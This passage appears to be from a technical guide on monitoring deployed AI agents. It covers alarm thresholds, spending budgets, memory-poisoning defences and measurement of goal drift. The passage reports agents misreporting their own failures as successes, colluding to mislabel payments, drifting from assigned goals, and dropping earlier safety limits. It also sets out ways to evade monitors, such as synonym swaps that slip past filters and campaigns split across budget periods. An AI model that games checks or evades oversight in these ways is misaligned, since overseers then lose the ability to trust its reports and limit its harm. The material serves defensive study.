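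A more skilful adversary would have narrowed the gap between the monitors. Singh calculates that the best adversary could expect 5.62 violations against the mixture and 5.92 against the single rate. Neither monitor stopped an honest deployment, but this was an easy test because the honest agents committed no violations. The experiment also provides little evidence about the bound, which allows about 12.4 excess violations for 24 tasks, more than the adversary averaged with no monitor.

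The bound leaves out three kinds of loss, which the overseer has to control separately. One comes from setting the reference rate too high. If honest agents violate a rule in 10% of tasks and the reference rate is 22.5%, an attacker can add 1,250 violations over 10,000 tasks without exceeding it. That is nearly five times the 257 in the table.

The monitor also doesn't account for the size of each violation. It counts the leak of an entire customer database as one event, the same as a misdirected $5 payment, and it can't undo either.

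The bound also assumes that the outcome records are correct. If the agent can mark its own failures as successes, K stays low and the alarm never sounds. For the supplier assistant, an event could be a comparison in which the assistant picks A but a clean copy of it picks another supplier. The overseer would have to run the copy and record its choice where the assistant can't change it.

Each time an overseer restarts the agent, a fresh monitor starts again with one dollar, so four restarts allow a total loss of up to five times the bound. The overseer should restart the agent only after investigating the alarm and removing its cause.

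### Budgets that refuse the next action

An alarm responds to harm that has already happened, whereas a budget can refuse an action that would push total harm over a limit. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) compares the two in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a day. A price alert then gives all the agents a reason to buy at once.

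Checks on individual orders approved every purchase, and losses exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With a thousand agents, losses were 48 times the limit. A circuit breaker halted all the agents once observed losses reached the limit. With it, final losses were 3% over the limit when losses were visible immediately, and 2.2 times the limit when they took as long to appear as the buying rush lasted.

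Before each order, a program outside the agents' control charges the budget 52% of the order's value, and it refuses any order that would overdraw the budget. The 52% is an estimate of the share that can't be recovered, and it should be too low only one time in twenty. Splitting a purchase into smaller orders doesn't help an attacker, because the charge is proportional to value. The charges stayed within the budget in every run. An attempt to move $1.5 million in small pieces got $459,000 through, which comes to about $239,000 in charges.

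The budget let through only 14% of the rush but then left too little for ordinary work until the next period. An attacker could exploit this to halt a company's purchasing. Giving each workflow its own share of the budget helped, as did letting a person approve a limited number of extra purchases.

How well a budget limits losses also depends on how accurate its charges are. When charges were half the correct level, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. This rose to 77% when colluding agents labelled final payments as refundable. Even with honest labels, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs if the event that triggered the rush also made losses harder to recover. Attackers can also get around a budget by spreading a campaign over several periods, as they can with the one-day limit for bank reports. A campaign spread over three budget periods got 72% of its value through.

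*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a budget that never resets. It counts only irreversible actions that break a written rule or come with evidence of an attack, so ordinary approved work doesn't use it up. With a budget of B and at most m irreversible actions per round of work, the agent can take no more than B + m − 1 unauthorised actions that break a written rule, however long it runs. If B is 5 and m is 3, the limit is seven.

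Catching actions that satisfy every written rule but go against the owner's wishes requires a reviewer. If the reviewer has at least a probability δ of catching each round that contains such an action, and stops the agent after the first catch, the expected number of these actions is at most m/δ. With δ = 0.2, this bound adds 15 to the seven.

The supplier assistant's biased recommendations are of this second kind, and low-and-slow manipulation keeps δ small. With one recommendation per round and a shift of half a standard deviation, the per-event threshold gives a limit of 161 recommendations, matching its detection delay of 161 rounds. Such a budget works much better for actions that a rule can recognise, such as sending out passwords, than for matters of judgement.

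Wu and colleagues also tested a system that gradually forgets past warnings. A warning set a risk score of 0.8, which fell by 30% each round, and the system blocked risky actions while the score was at least 0.5. After one quiet round the score was 0.56 and every attack failed. After two it was 0.39, and 97% succeeded. When the score never fell, the attacks failed however long the attacker waited. But in another test the system completed no run in full, because it had no procedure for clearing a warning. An overseer should let a named person clear warnings after checking the cause.

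The system in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) estimates the risk of each step an agent proposes. If a step would exceed the remaining risk budget, the system refuses it and has the agent propose another instead of ending the task. This preserves more useful work, but a hostile agent could keep proposing steps until it found one whose risk the system underestimates. The overseer should therefore limit the number of attempts and log the refusals.

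The limit must also be enforced where the agent can't bypass it. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of AI agents overspending. It prefers a cap enforced by the cloud provider, which cuts off service automatically, to one in the customer's own code, which other programs can bypass. For payments, the equivalent is a limit enforced by the bank or card issuer.

An overseer of the supplier assistant could combine an alarm with a budget. Suppose the company can bear $50,000 of misdirected spending a year, or 50 units. Alongside the CUSUM, the overseer keeps a second running total of the scores that subtracts no allowance and also never falls below zero. A person has to approve any recommendation that would take this total above 50. An honest assistant that makes 520 recommendations a year would reach 50 by chance in about one year in twenty. A manipulator who could keep the CUSUM just below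 its limit would reach 50 after 168 recommendations, or about 17 weeks. Without the budget, the same manipulator would accumulate 138 units by the end of the year.

The second total should keep accumulating when the CUSUM restarts after an alarm. It also needs an accurate baseline, because it has no allowance to absorb small errors. If the baseline is 0.05 too low, honest recommendations alone will use up about 26 of the 50 units in a year.

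## Checking persistent memory

A budget limits how much an agent can lose, but it doesn't remove the note that is misdirecting the spending. If that note stays in persistent memory, it will keep influencing recommendations after the overseer has closed the alarm and restarted the agent, so the overseer also has to check the memory.

### From writing to action

The supplier assistant writes its January note about A's quick support and stores it with many others. In May, someone asks for a comparison of suppliers. A search program picks the four notes most similar to the request and gives them to the model, which recommends A. The overseer can check something different at each stage.

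| Stage | What happens | What the overseer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The agent or a separate program saves the note | Its source, its wording, and whether it contradicts other notes |
| Storage | The note waits, or the agent rewrites it | Whether it still matches the approved copy, and who changed it |
| Retrieval | A search program selects it for a task | Which notes came with it, and how they bear on this task |
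| Action | The agent uses it | Whether the agent would have acted differently without it |

An ordinary event record suits payments, which happen once and do their harm on a known date. A note in memory can influence an agent each time it is retrieved. If the search program retrieves the January note in 40 of the next 80 comparisons, the record shows one write, even though the note has had 40 chances to affect a recommendation. Counting writes, as someone used to insider-threat detection might, therefore works poorly here and also raises false alarms whenever an agent tidies its notes. Counting the recommendations that followed retrieval of each source's notes is more useful.

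The delay can also mislead an investigation. A CUSUM of A's wins estimates when the recommendations began to shift. If the assistant first retrieved the January note in May, that estimate will be May, and a reviewer who reads only the notes written in May will miss the January note. The reviewer should start from the list of retrieved notes and look up when the assistant wrote each one.

Finally, notes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. The notes about multi-year contracts and B's outage may both be true, but they favor A when the assistant retrieves them together and has no note about A's own outage.

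### Hidden instructions in deployed products

Microsoft's February 2026 study is still the best evidence that people try to manipulate the memory of AI assistants in public use. The hidden prompts it found came from real businesses rather than criminals, in more than a dozen industries including finance and health. Most of the prompts told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, and the most aggressive put whole passages of marketing copy into its memory. The companies needed little skill, because free tools generate links that open an assistant with the prompt already filled in.

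Microsoft advises security teams to search emails, chat messages and click records for links to AI assistants whose pre-filled text contains words such as "remember" or "trusted source". That search shows who may have clicked, but not whether an assistant saved anything. The next step is to check those people's saved memories, which Microsoft 365 Copilot lists in its settings. Microsoft also says it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours.

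In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested 25 planted documents on the public web versions of several assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the intended false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. The attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so these figures aren't success rates for attacks in general, but they do show that the products' own protections weren't enough.

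A product's design can also help by accident. Mem0, a memory system for agents, uses a language model to reword entries before storing them. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) reports that this rewording made one kind of planted entry impossible to retrieve, although the same kind succeeded every time in a store that kept the original text. That attack depended on exact wording, but a plain statement that A has fast support would survive rewording.

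### Filters at writing

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on 1,227 cases and ten language models. In some cases, a single memory entry was openly harmful. In others, several plausible entries did harm only when the agent retrieved them together, or an entry had no effect until a certain kind of task came up. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent gave the attacker's intended answer.

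| Defence | Single entry | Several together | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check at writing | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Language-model judge at writing | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41% | 20% | 54% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Consistency check, unusual-entry filter and source preference combined | 4% | 12% | 14% |

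Gao and colleagues conclude that filters that check entries as they are written to memory have a structural blind spot for the second and third kinds of case. The consistency check's results fit this conclusion, since it removed about nine tenths of the harm from single entries but only 56% to 64% of the harm from the other two kinds. The judge's results fit less well, since it cut harm from dormant entries by 75%, about as much as for single entries. An entry that says what to do "when preparing the monthly report" states its condition openly, so a judge can assess what will happen when that condition is met.

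Combined entries are harder to catch. Gao and colleagues tracked the outcomes of such cases with a filter on writes to memory. In 39% of them, the entries got into memory but no single search returned them all. When a search did return them all, they caused harm 84% of the time. So the agent often avoided harm because the search missed an entry, rather than because the filter worked. The preference for reliable sources probably helps for the same reason, since ranking one entry lower leaves the set incomplete. Dormant entries got through every stage and caused harm in 47% of cases.

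Pulipaka and colleagues tested warnings in the agent's instructions. Without the warnings, six models saved a false memory about the user's preferences or beliefs in 64% to nearly 100% of cases. Instructions that a program had refined against attacks cut the rate to about 6% or less on every model. When the attacker adapted to those instructions, the rate rose to 65% on Kimi K2.6 but stayed at zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Marking outside text as untrusted kept the rate under the adapted attack to 3% on Kimi, but it was still 67% on DeepSeek V4 Pro. An overseer therefore has to test such a defence on the model it will protect, and test it again after an update.

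These defences do nothing about entries already in the store. Some products also use a separate program to write memories from the conversation, and instructions to the agent don't control that program. Scanning documents before the agent reads them avoids the second problem. Pulipaka and colleagues also trained detectors on the models' internal activations, and these detectors reached an AUC above 0.95 with as few as 125 training documents. Both methods look for text meant to make the agent save something, so they would miss the pages about supplier A.

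Another approach gives each entry a trust score. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tried this on an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. Depending on the threshold, the filter either blocked every entry or missed subtle attacks. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help* (2026) identifies one reason for such failures, which is that a false entry in a confident tone earns a high score. The paper proposes

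trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content).

A page's overall score can't exceed the score of its source, so a polished page that scores 0.9 for content but comes from an unknown publisher that scores 0.3 gets 0.3.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also found that correct memories protect an agent. When the agent already had six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient, the attack success rate with GPT-4o-mini fell from 62% to under 7%. They tested only one pair of patients and one question, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. Loading an agent with approved notes before it starts work is still worth doing because it takes little effort.

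### An anomaly score for new entries

A planted entry can do harm only if the search program picks it, so it has to resemble future requests. Gowda's MEMSAD turns that requirement into a test. It takes the embedding of a new entry and measures its cosine similarity to each recent request, where 1 means that the two embeddings point the same way. The score is

½ × highest similarity + ½ × average similarity,

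and the filter rejects an entry that scores more than two standard deviations above the mean for accepted entries. Suppose accepted entries average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the limit is 0.56. An entry with a highest similarity of 0.85 and an average of 0.35 scores 0.60, and the filter rejects it.

Gowda proves that an attacker who gradually moves an embedding to lower its highest similarity also makes the entry harder to retrieve. But attackers change words instead of moving the embedding directly, and many synonyms have almost the same embedding. Replacing four or five words per entry got 80% to 100% of planted entries past the filter, with no loss in retrieval.

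Even without this trick, the filter caught only 40% of the entries in one attack, 20% in a second and none in a third. It caught all of the third attack's entries after it was calibrated on requests like those the attack targeted. False alarms were very rare. The AUCs for the first two attacks were 0.91 and 0.82, so the score ranks entries much better than one would guess from the catch rates at its fixed limit. An overseer could add up the scores of each publisher's entries instead of rejecting entries one at a time. By the conversion given earlier, an AUC of 0.82 corresponds to a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations, which a CUSUM would detect within about ten entries.

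The method works less well for a specialised agent. Almost every honest note in the supplier assistant's memory resembles future requests about suppliers, because that resemblance makes it useful. A note with a high score is likely to matter, so reviewers can use the scores to decide which notes to read first, but a high score is not evidence that a note is false.

### Recording where each entry came from

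Records of origin, used in older investigations, also work well for checking persistent memory. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) logs which agent created each entry, by what route, and every later change with its date. If one agent turns out to be compromised, the overseer can isolate everything it wrote.

Agents complicate this by writing their own summaries. A digital signature can prove that the supplier assistant wrote a note, but it gives no information about the web page the note was based on. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore signs each entry, records it in a log that nobody can rewrite, and adds weighted links to the earlier entries that influenced it. If strong links lead back to an outside source, the new entry inherits the label "untrusted". The agent may still read the entry, but a gate blocks any sensitive action, such as a payment, that relies on it.

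In a simulation without live model calls, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack, while MemLineage stopped all three. With a live model in a deliberately vulnerable set-up, the attack succeeded in all six banking tasks with signatures alone and in none with MemLineage. Six tasks are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they show why signatures aren't enough.

Repeated rewriting weakens the link between a memory and its source. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 0.7 times as strong, so the fifth has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. A cut-off of 0.3 would keep the source after one rewriting but drop it by the fifth. An agent that condenses its notes every month would therefore lose the source in five months, even if the manipulator did nothing to hide it.

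Counting every link as strong would preserve the trail, but nearly all of the supplier assistant's notes come from web pages, so the label would cover most of its memory and the gate would block most of its work. For an agent like this, the links are more useful for grouping notes by publisher so that the overseer can test each group.

### DriftGuard: predicting what a memory will do

Pan and colleagues, who developed DriftGuard, give the example of an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories before it searches for a flight and pays. The second memory is harmless but looks suspicious because its wording is unusual, it closely matches the request, and the model gives it a lot of attention. The third reads like routine guidance but supplies a payment address that an attacker controls. The agent follows it, leaks the user's credentials and reports a successful booking. Neutralising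 the third memory prevents the leak, but neutralising any of the others makes no difference.

Finding this out directly requires rerunning the rest of the task once for each memory, which is too slow for a live agent. DriftGuard does the reruns in advance and trains a model to predict their results. This offline part has five steps.

1. Save the agent's state just before an action, including its tools and the memories it has retrieved.
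2. Run the task to its end with those memories unchanged.
3. Have a language model rewrite one memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction but keep the useful facts, then run the task again from the same point.
4. Compare the two runs. Did the agent's next action change? Did a successful attack fail, did a rule violation disappear, or did a failed task succeed?
5. Repeat the comparison three times and take the majority answer to each question.

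An action counts as changed if the agent picks a different tool, gives it different arguments or takes the required steps in a different order. For the memory with the false payment address, the first three answers would be yes, because the payment details go to another address, the attack fails and the credentials stay private. The fourth answer depends on whether the original booking had really gone through. The agents in the tests retrieved four memories at a time, so each action needed 3 × (1 + 4) = 15 runs.

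For live use, Pan and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to predict the four answers before the agent acts, based on the task, the history so far, the memory in question and the other memories retrieved with it. The risk score is the highest of the four predicted probabilities. If the score reaches the limit, a larger model rewrites the memory before the agent uses it.

The table compares how well DriftGuard and Claude Opus 5 picked out harmful memories on three benchmarks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. Claude Opus 5 did best among the general models that Pan and colleagues gave a few examples and asked to do the same job.

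| Benchmark | Memories that cause drift | AUC, Claude Opus 5 | AUC, DriftGuard | Caught by DriftGuard at 10% false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 67% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 0.85 | 0.94 | 73% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 0.73 | 0.83 | 55% |

DriftGuard had trained on other runs from the same benchmarks, which gave it an advantage over a model that saw only a few examples. On MPBench, when it catches 55% of harmful memories at a 10% false-flag rate, only about one in five of its flags is correct. A false flag does little harm if rewriting preserves the useful content, but when Pan and colleagues lowered the limit until DriftGuard rewrote nearly everything, task success collapsed.

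Removing the task history from the model's input lowered its AUC on AgentPoison from 0.94 to 0.86. The same memory can be harmless in one task and harmful in another, and a filter that runs when the memory is written cannot detect this difference.

Pan and colleagues then tested DriftGuard as a live defence against three kinds of attack on three further benchmarks. They compared it with other defences, including A-MemGuard, which also works at retrieval. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes A-MemGuard as comparing the reasoning that each retrieved memory leads to and looking for memories that diverge from the rest. The table gives the range across the nine combinations of attack and benchmark, and the average overhead on 100 tasks.

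| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed | Added seconds per task | Added tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20–77% | 12–60% | 0 | 0 |
| Language model that inspects retrieved memories | 9–20% | 39–62% | 8.5 | 3,127 |
| A-MemGuard | 7–14% | 43–64% | 6.2 | 2,603 |
| DriftGuard | 3–6% | 53–77% | 1.5 | 986 |

The largest gain was against dormant memories on one benchmark, where attack success fell from 77% to 3% and task completion rose from 12% to 56%. These figures all come from attacked agents, so they don't show how rewriting affects an agent with a clean memory. The reported overhead also excludes the offline runs. Pan and colleagues warn that the defence may not work for new kinds of task or attack.

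Both retrieval checks would work poorly on the supplier assistant. If three of its four retrieved notes favour A, A-MemGuard may flag the honest note about A's outage because it diverges from the others. DriftGuard's rewriting step needs a suspected instruction or association to remove, but "A cut its prices" reads like an ordinary fact. Deleting the whole note would reveal its influence. DriftGuard also changes only one memory at a time, so, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't capture the combined effect of several.

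### Audits by removal

A CUSUM can show that A's wins have risen and roughly when the rise began, but it can't identify which note caused it. Removing a note and repeating the comparison shows whether that note is the cause. The two methods work well in sequence, with the removal test run after the CUSUM detects a rise.

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from harmful events that someone has already noticed. For each one, it deletes a retrieved memory entry, replays the event and measures how much the harm falls. It combines this measure with a second score that is higher for entries contradicting others on the same subject, then deletes the entries that rank highest overall. In tests where 15% to 20% of the entries were planted, attack success fell from 50–83% to zero in five of six settings and from 70% to 10% in the sixth. Deleting the same number of entries at random made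 little difference.

Tan and colleagues measured success on the same tasks they had used to find the bad entries, so their result shows that the audit repairs known failures, but not how well it handles new ones. The audit also became less effective as the share of planted entries grew. It needs a plainly harmful event, and a slightly generous recommendation isn't one, so the overseer of the supplier assistant would have to measure how often A wins over many comparisons, with and without a note.

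Entries that act together can defeat single removals, depending on how they combine. Gao and colleagues measure this for a pair of entries as

interaction = effect of removing the first + effect of removing the second − effect of removing both.

Suppose an effect of 1 means that the recommendation changes. If the assistant picks A only when it sees both notes, removing either one changes the result, so single removals find both notes, and the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If either note is enough for it to pick A, removing just one has no effect, so single removals find neither note, and the interaction is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

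In the combined cases that Gao and colleagues tested, the interaction averaged +0.18, which suggests that the entries tended to depend on one another. Removing the whole set turned 89% of the harmful answers into correct ones. A vendor who publishes the same claim under a dozen names creates the opposite situation, because deleting one note leaves eleven others. Testing every pair wouldn't help much either, and a store of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs. The overseer should remove all the notes from one publisher at once, or all those that favour one supplier, which is possible only if the memory records where each note came from.

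### Retiring entries that have become wrong

Some notes are correct at first but go out of date. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studied stored answers whose underlying facts later changed. Many memory systems add a vote when an entry proves right, subtract one when it proves wrong, and retire the entry when its count gets low enough. An entry with years of good votes can therefore stay in use long after it has gone wrong, a problem that the CUSUM's floor at zero prevents.

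Equal votes are also the wrong weights. Suppose the note that A answers within the hour is wrong for 5% of support requests at first and later for 25%. The log-likelihood ratio is log(0.25/0.05), or 1.61, for a failure and log(0.75/0.95), or −0.24, for a success, so a failure should count about seven times as much. With scores of +7 and −1, the average per request is

before: 0.05 × 7 − 0.95 = −0.6

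after: 0.25 × 7 − 0.75 = +1.0.

With scores of +1 and −1, the average after the change is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. The evidence against the note keeps shrinking even though the note has become five times less reliable.

Zhou and colleagues replayed 156 cases in which a stored answer had gone out of date. Two vote-counting rules modelled on existing systems left about half of the outdated entries in use at the end, while a CUSUM with the right weights left 2%. The average delay before retirement was about 4,000 uses for the counters and 67 for the CUSUM. The advantage was smaller on real changes to the Wikidata database, where the CUSUM left 37% of outdated entries in use, compared with 84% for the counters.

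The method requires a reliable way to check whether each answer was right. The overseer can check support times against the support log, but has no such check for "finance likes multi-year contracts". The method also can't retire a true note that misleads by what it leaves out. For example, the note about B's outage in March will never fail a check, because the outage did happen.

### Comparing today's memory with the approved copy

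The accounting practice of keeping dated copies can be applied to memory almost unchanged, and text takes up so little space that an overseer can keep a copy for every day. How much change the overseer sees depends on which earlier copy they compare with. Suppose someone approved the supplier assistant's 60 notes on 5 January, and it has 75 on 30 June. Only the wording of one note has changed since the day before. Compared with the January copy, 45 notes are the same, 9 have new wording, 6 are gone and 21 are new.

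These counts don't show whether the changes matter. To find out, the overseer gives each version of the memory to a separate copy of the assistant, with the same model and instructions, and has each copy redo 100 old comparisons whose prices and contract terms are on file.

| Memory | Comparisons that A wins |
|---|---|
| Approved on 5 January | 30 |
| Yesterday's | 79 |
| Today's | 80 |
| Today's, without the 21 new notes | 62 |
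| Today's, with the old wording of the 9 changed notes | 70 |
| Today's, with the 6 deleted notes put back | 68 |

A daily check would have missed the change every day for six months, because a difference of one win since the day before could easily be chance. The difference since January is 50 wins, which could not easily be chance.

The last three rows narrow the search by reversing each kind of change separately. This lowers A's wins by 18, 10 and 12, which add up to 40. Reversing all the changes restores the January memory and lowers A's wins by 50. The effects of the changes therefore partly overlap, as happens when several notes repeat the same claim. The reviewer can divide the 21 new notes by publisher and repeat the test.

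A removal test on today's memory alone would have missed the six deleted notes, because it can only remove notes that are still there. Neither method can find a note that the assistant never wrote, such as one about A's outage, so the overseer still needs to check the suppliers' status pages.

As with other baselines, a person should decide which changes to accept, and the next approved copy should be January's notes plus those changes. The overseer should also save the search program's settings with each copy, because different settings can bring up different notes from the same memory.

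If A had still won about 80 comparisons with the January notes, the cause would lie outside the memory. The overseer would then have to check for changes to the model or its instructions, and measure what the assistant prefers when its memory stays the same.

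## Measuring drift in goals and preferences

An overseer can't tell from a log of choices alone whether an agent's preferences have changed. If the supplier assistant picks A in June, A may have become cheaper, someone may have told the assistant to favour quick support, or the assistant may give support more weight than it did in January. To find out, the overseer has to give the agent the same choice again with the same facts and instructions. Researchers call a lasting change in preference "goal drift" when the preference concerns an assigned goal, such as finding the cheapest adequate supplier.

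### Four changes that look alike

| What changed | Example | How to tell | Is it a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | A cut its prices | The old choice returns with the old prices | Not if the new price is correct |
| Instructions | The finance chief asks for multi-year contracts | The old choice returns without the instruction | Not if the finance chief may give it |
| Style | Reports become shorter and warmer | The choices stay the same | Usually not, but flattery can be |
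| Priorities | Quick support now outweighs price | The new choice remains with the old facts and instructions | Yes, unless someone entitled to approve it did so |

Departing from a plan doesn't prove drift. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) followed agents that spent hours and around a thousand model calls building a browser game. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's score for following its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run. Its score for staying on the assigned goal remained at 100%, because most of the unplanned work had been approved later.

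An agent can also fail by not updating its goal when the user's request changes. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.592 when the request stayed the same and 0.184 in the hardest conversations, where the user changed the request and outdated versions remained in the text. Scores for four models from other developers fell almost as much. A monitor that scored agents higher for keeping the same goal would rate these agents well. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* notes that testers still have no accepted criterion for separating goal drift from acceptable adaptation.

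### A fund manager with two goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. An agent manages the portfolio and trades once per simulated quarter. Its instructions assign one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. News articles and emails then push it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ordering it to switch. Each stock serves only one of the two goals, so every purchase shows which goal the agent is following.

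The main score compares a run without pressure to a run with it. If an agent puts 80% of its available budget into the right stocks in the first run and 60% in the second, the drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A second score, for inaction, measures how many of the wrong stocks the agent keeps when it should sell them. Both scores count drift away from the goal and record anything in the other direction as zero, so chance differences between runs can only raise the average.

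In the first test, the pressure lasted 30 quarters. In the second, the agent had to pursue profit for up to 64 quarters and then return to low emissions for the last ten. The longest runs exceeded 100,000 tokens. The table combines the results for a profit goal under pressure, where the instructions only stated the goal, with the results for the return from a temporary goal.

| Model | Drift score under pressure | After a temporary goal |
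|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | Bought the right stocks in all 240 runs and kept few of the wrong ones |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Substantial drift |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Without pressure, bought the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial drift after only 16 quarters |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the worst in the first test and the best in the second, so one test isn't enough to rank models by their resistance to drift. The second test also always used stronger instructions, which told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal. In the first test, stronger instructions significantly reduced drift in every model. When the goal was low emissions and the instructions were weaker, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37.

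Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through purchases. A monitor that checked only the supplier assistant's new recommendations would miss the assistant's failure to advise the company to end an overpriced contract with A.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, most agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

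### Newer models can inherit drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It scored the agent's current holdings instead of its purchases to date, so an agent that corrected itself could return to a drift score of zero. Over 30 quarters of pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed close to zero.

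Each model then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with the full record of its trades. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode on, usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently followed their instructions. When the inherited record included 32 quarters of trading toward a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Several others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

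Every takeover in the pressure test continued from the same drifting run, so the results don't show how often drift spreads. Most models also recovered much better in a second setting, a simulated emergency room where the agent had to rank patients. Still, an overseer shouldn't expect a model upgrade to correct the supplier assistant's drift. Before the new model takes over, the overseer should run the same comparisons on it with and without the old record.

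An agent can also stop following a limit when nobody is pressuring it to. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested whether agents still followed earlier safety limits when they resumed a task. All seven models sometimes failed, and GPT-5.5 did so in up to 11.5% of cases. In *3D GameDev Arena*, GPT-6 Astra kept to its goal throughout, but building a game doesn't test resistance to a competing goal.

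### Beliefs that change through reading and discussion

An agent's beliefs can shift even when its assigned goal stays the same. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures this by asking models for their views before and after they discuss or read something. It also has the models choose actions that imply a view. The table shows the percentage of answers and actions that changed.

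| Model | Stated views, after debate | Actions, after debate | Stated views, after reading | Actions, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |

The debates covered moral dilemmas and safety questions, while the reading material was political, so the two halves of the table aren't directly comparable. The models had also already disagreed on the safety questions, which probably made large shifts more likely. Some answers might have changed anyway if the models had just been asked again.

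In longer attempts at persuasion, the assistant's stated views changed early, while its actions kept changing as the conversation approached ten rounds. An overseer who only asks the assistant for its opinion could miss a continuing change in its recommendations.

Hiding the sentences most relevant to each question didn't consistently reduce the effect of reading. The overall slant of a long document may matter more than any single passage, which would make the cause harder to find by searching the text. Geng and colleagues measured the shifts immediately, so they don't know how long the shifts would last.

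Repeated questioning can itself change the answers. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, gave groups of ten agents different opinions on electric-car subsidies and surveyed them after each of 20 rounds of discussion. The spread of opinion among Claude Opus 5 agents fell from 0.47 to 0.16. It also fell, to 0.14, when the agents had no discussion and saw only their own earlier answers, so the drop need not reflect peer pressure.

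In another test, the agents started with firmly opposed roles. All of them kept to their side for 20 rounds without discussion, but 40% of the Claude Opus 5 agents ended on the other side when there was discussion. This comparison shows that discussion caused the change. However, a model may abandon an assigned opinion more easily than a preference it acquired in training.

Small changes can also add up across copies. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found that few simulated people changed their values during repeated conversations (1.9% with GPT-4o, on a strict measure), but it warns that such conversations can distort the values of the whole population. The overseer should measure all copies together as well as each one, as with totals of recommendations.

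### Evidence that drift levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift often settles at a steady level instead of growing without limit. At each turn of a conversation, they compared a model's next-word probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. The gap stayed within a fairly narrow band. Reminding Llama 3.1 8B of its goal lowered its estimated steady level of drift from 20.4 to 17.6.

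A simple version of their model shows what this would mean. If each turn pushes the agent away by u and a fraction r of the existing gap closes, then

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ − rDₜ + u,

and the gap D settles at u/r. With a push of 2 and a closing rate of 10%, it settles at 20. Doubling the push doubles the level, so levelling off gives no protection against someone who keeps pushing harder.

The evidence for a force that pulls agents back is also weak. Dongre and colleagues estimated it by checking whether large gaps tended to shrink at the next turn. Random variation produces the same pattern, because an unusually high reading is likely to be followed by a lower one. Their conversations lasted about ten turns and used fairly small models. In Arike and colleagues' much longer runs, drift grew with the length of the temporary phase. An overseer should try goal reminders, which take little effort, but keep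 measuring drift.

### Repeating the same choices

A probe set is a fixed set of questions or choices that the overseer repeatedly gives an agent. For the supplier assistant, one probe might offer supplier X at $100,000 a year with support within four hours, and supplier Y at $115,000 with support within one hour. The question contains all the relevant facts. Some probes use invented names, and others give the same descriptions to suppliers A and B. If the assistant's choices shift only when A's name appears, it has come to favour A. If they also shift with invented names, it has changed how it weighs price against support speed.

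Suppose the assistant makes 400 of these choices a week and at first picks the cheaper supplier in 80% of them. The standard error of the difference between two weeks is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.028, or about 2.8 percentage points.

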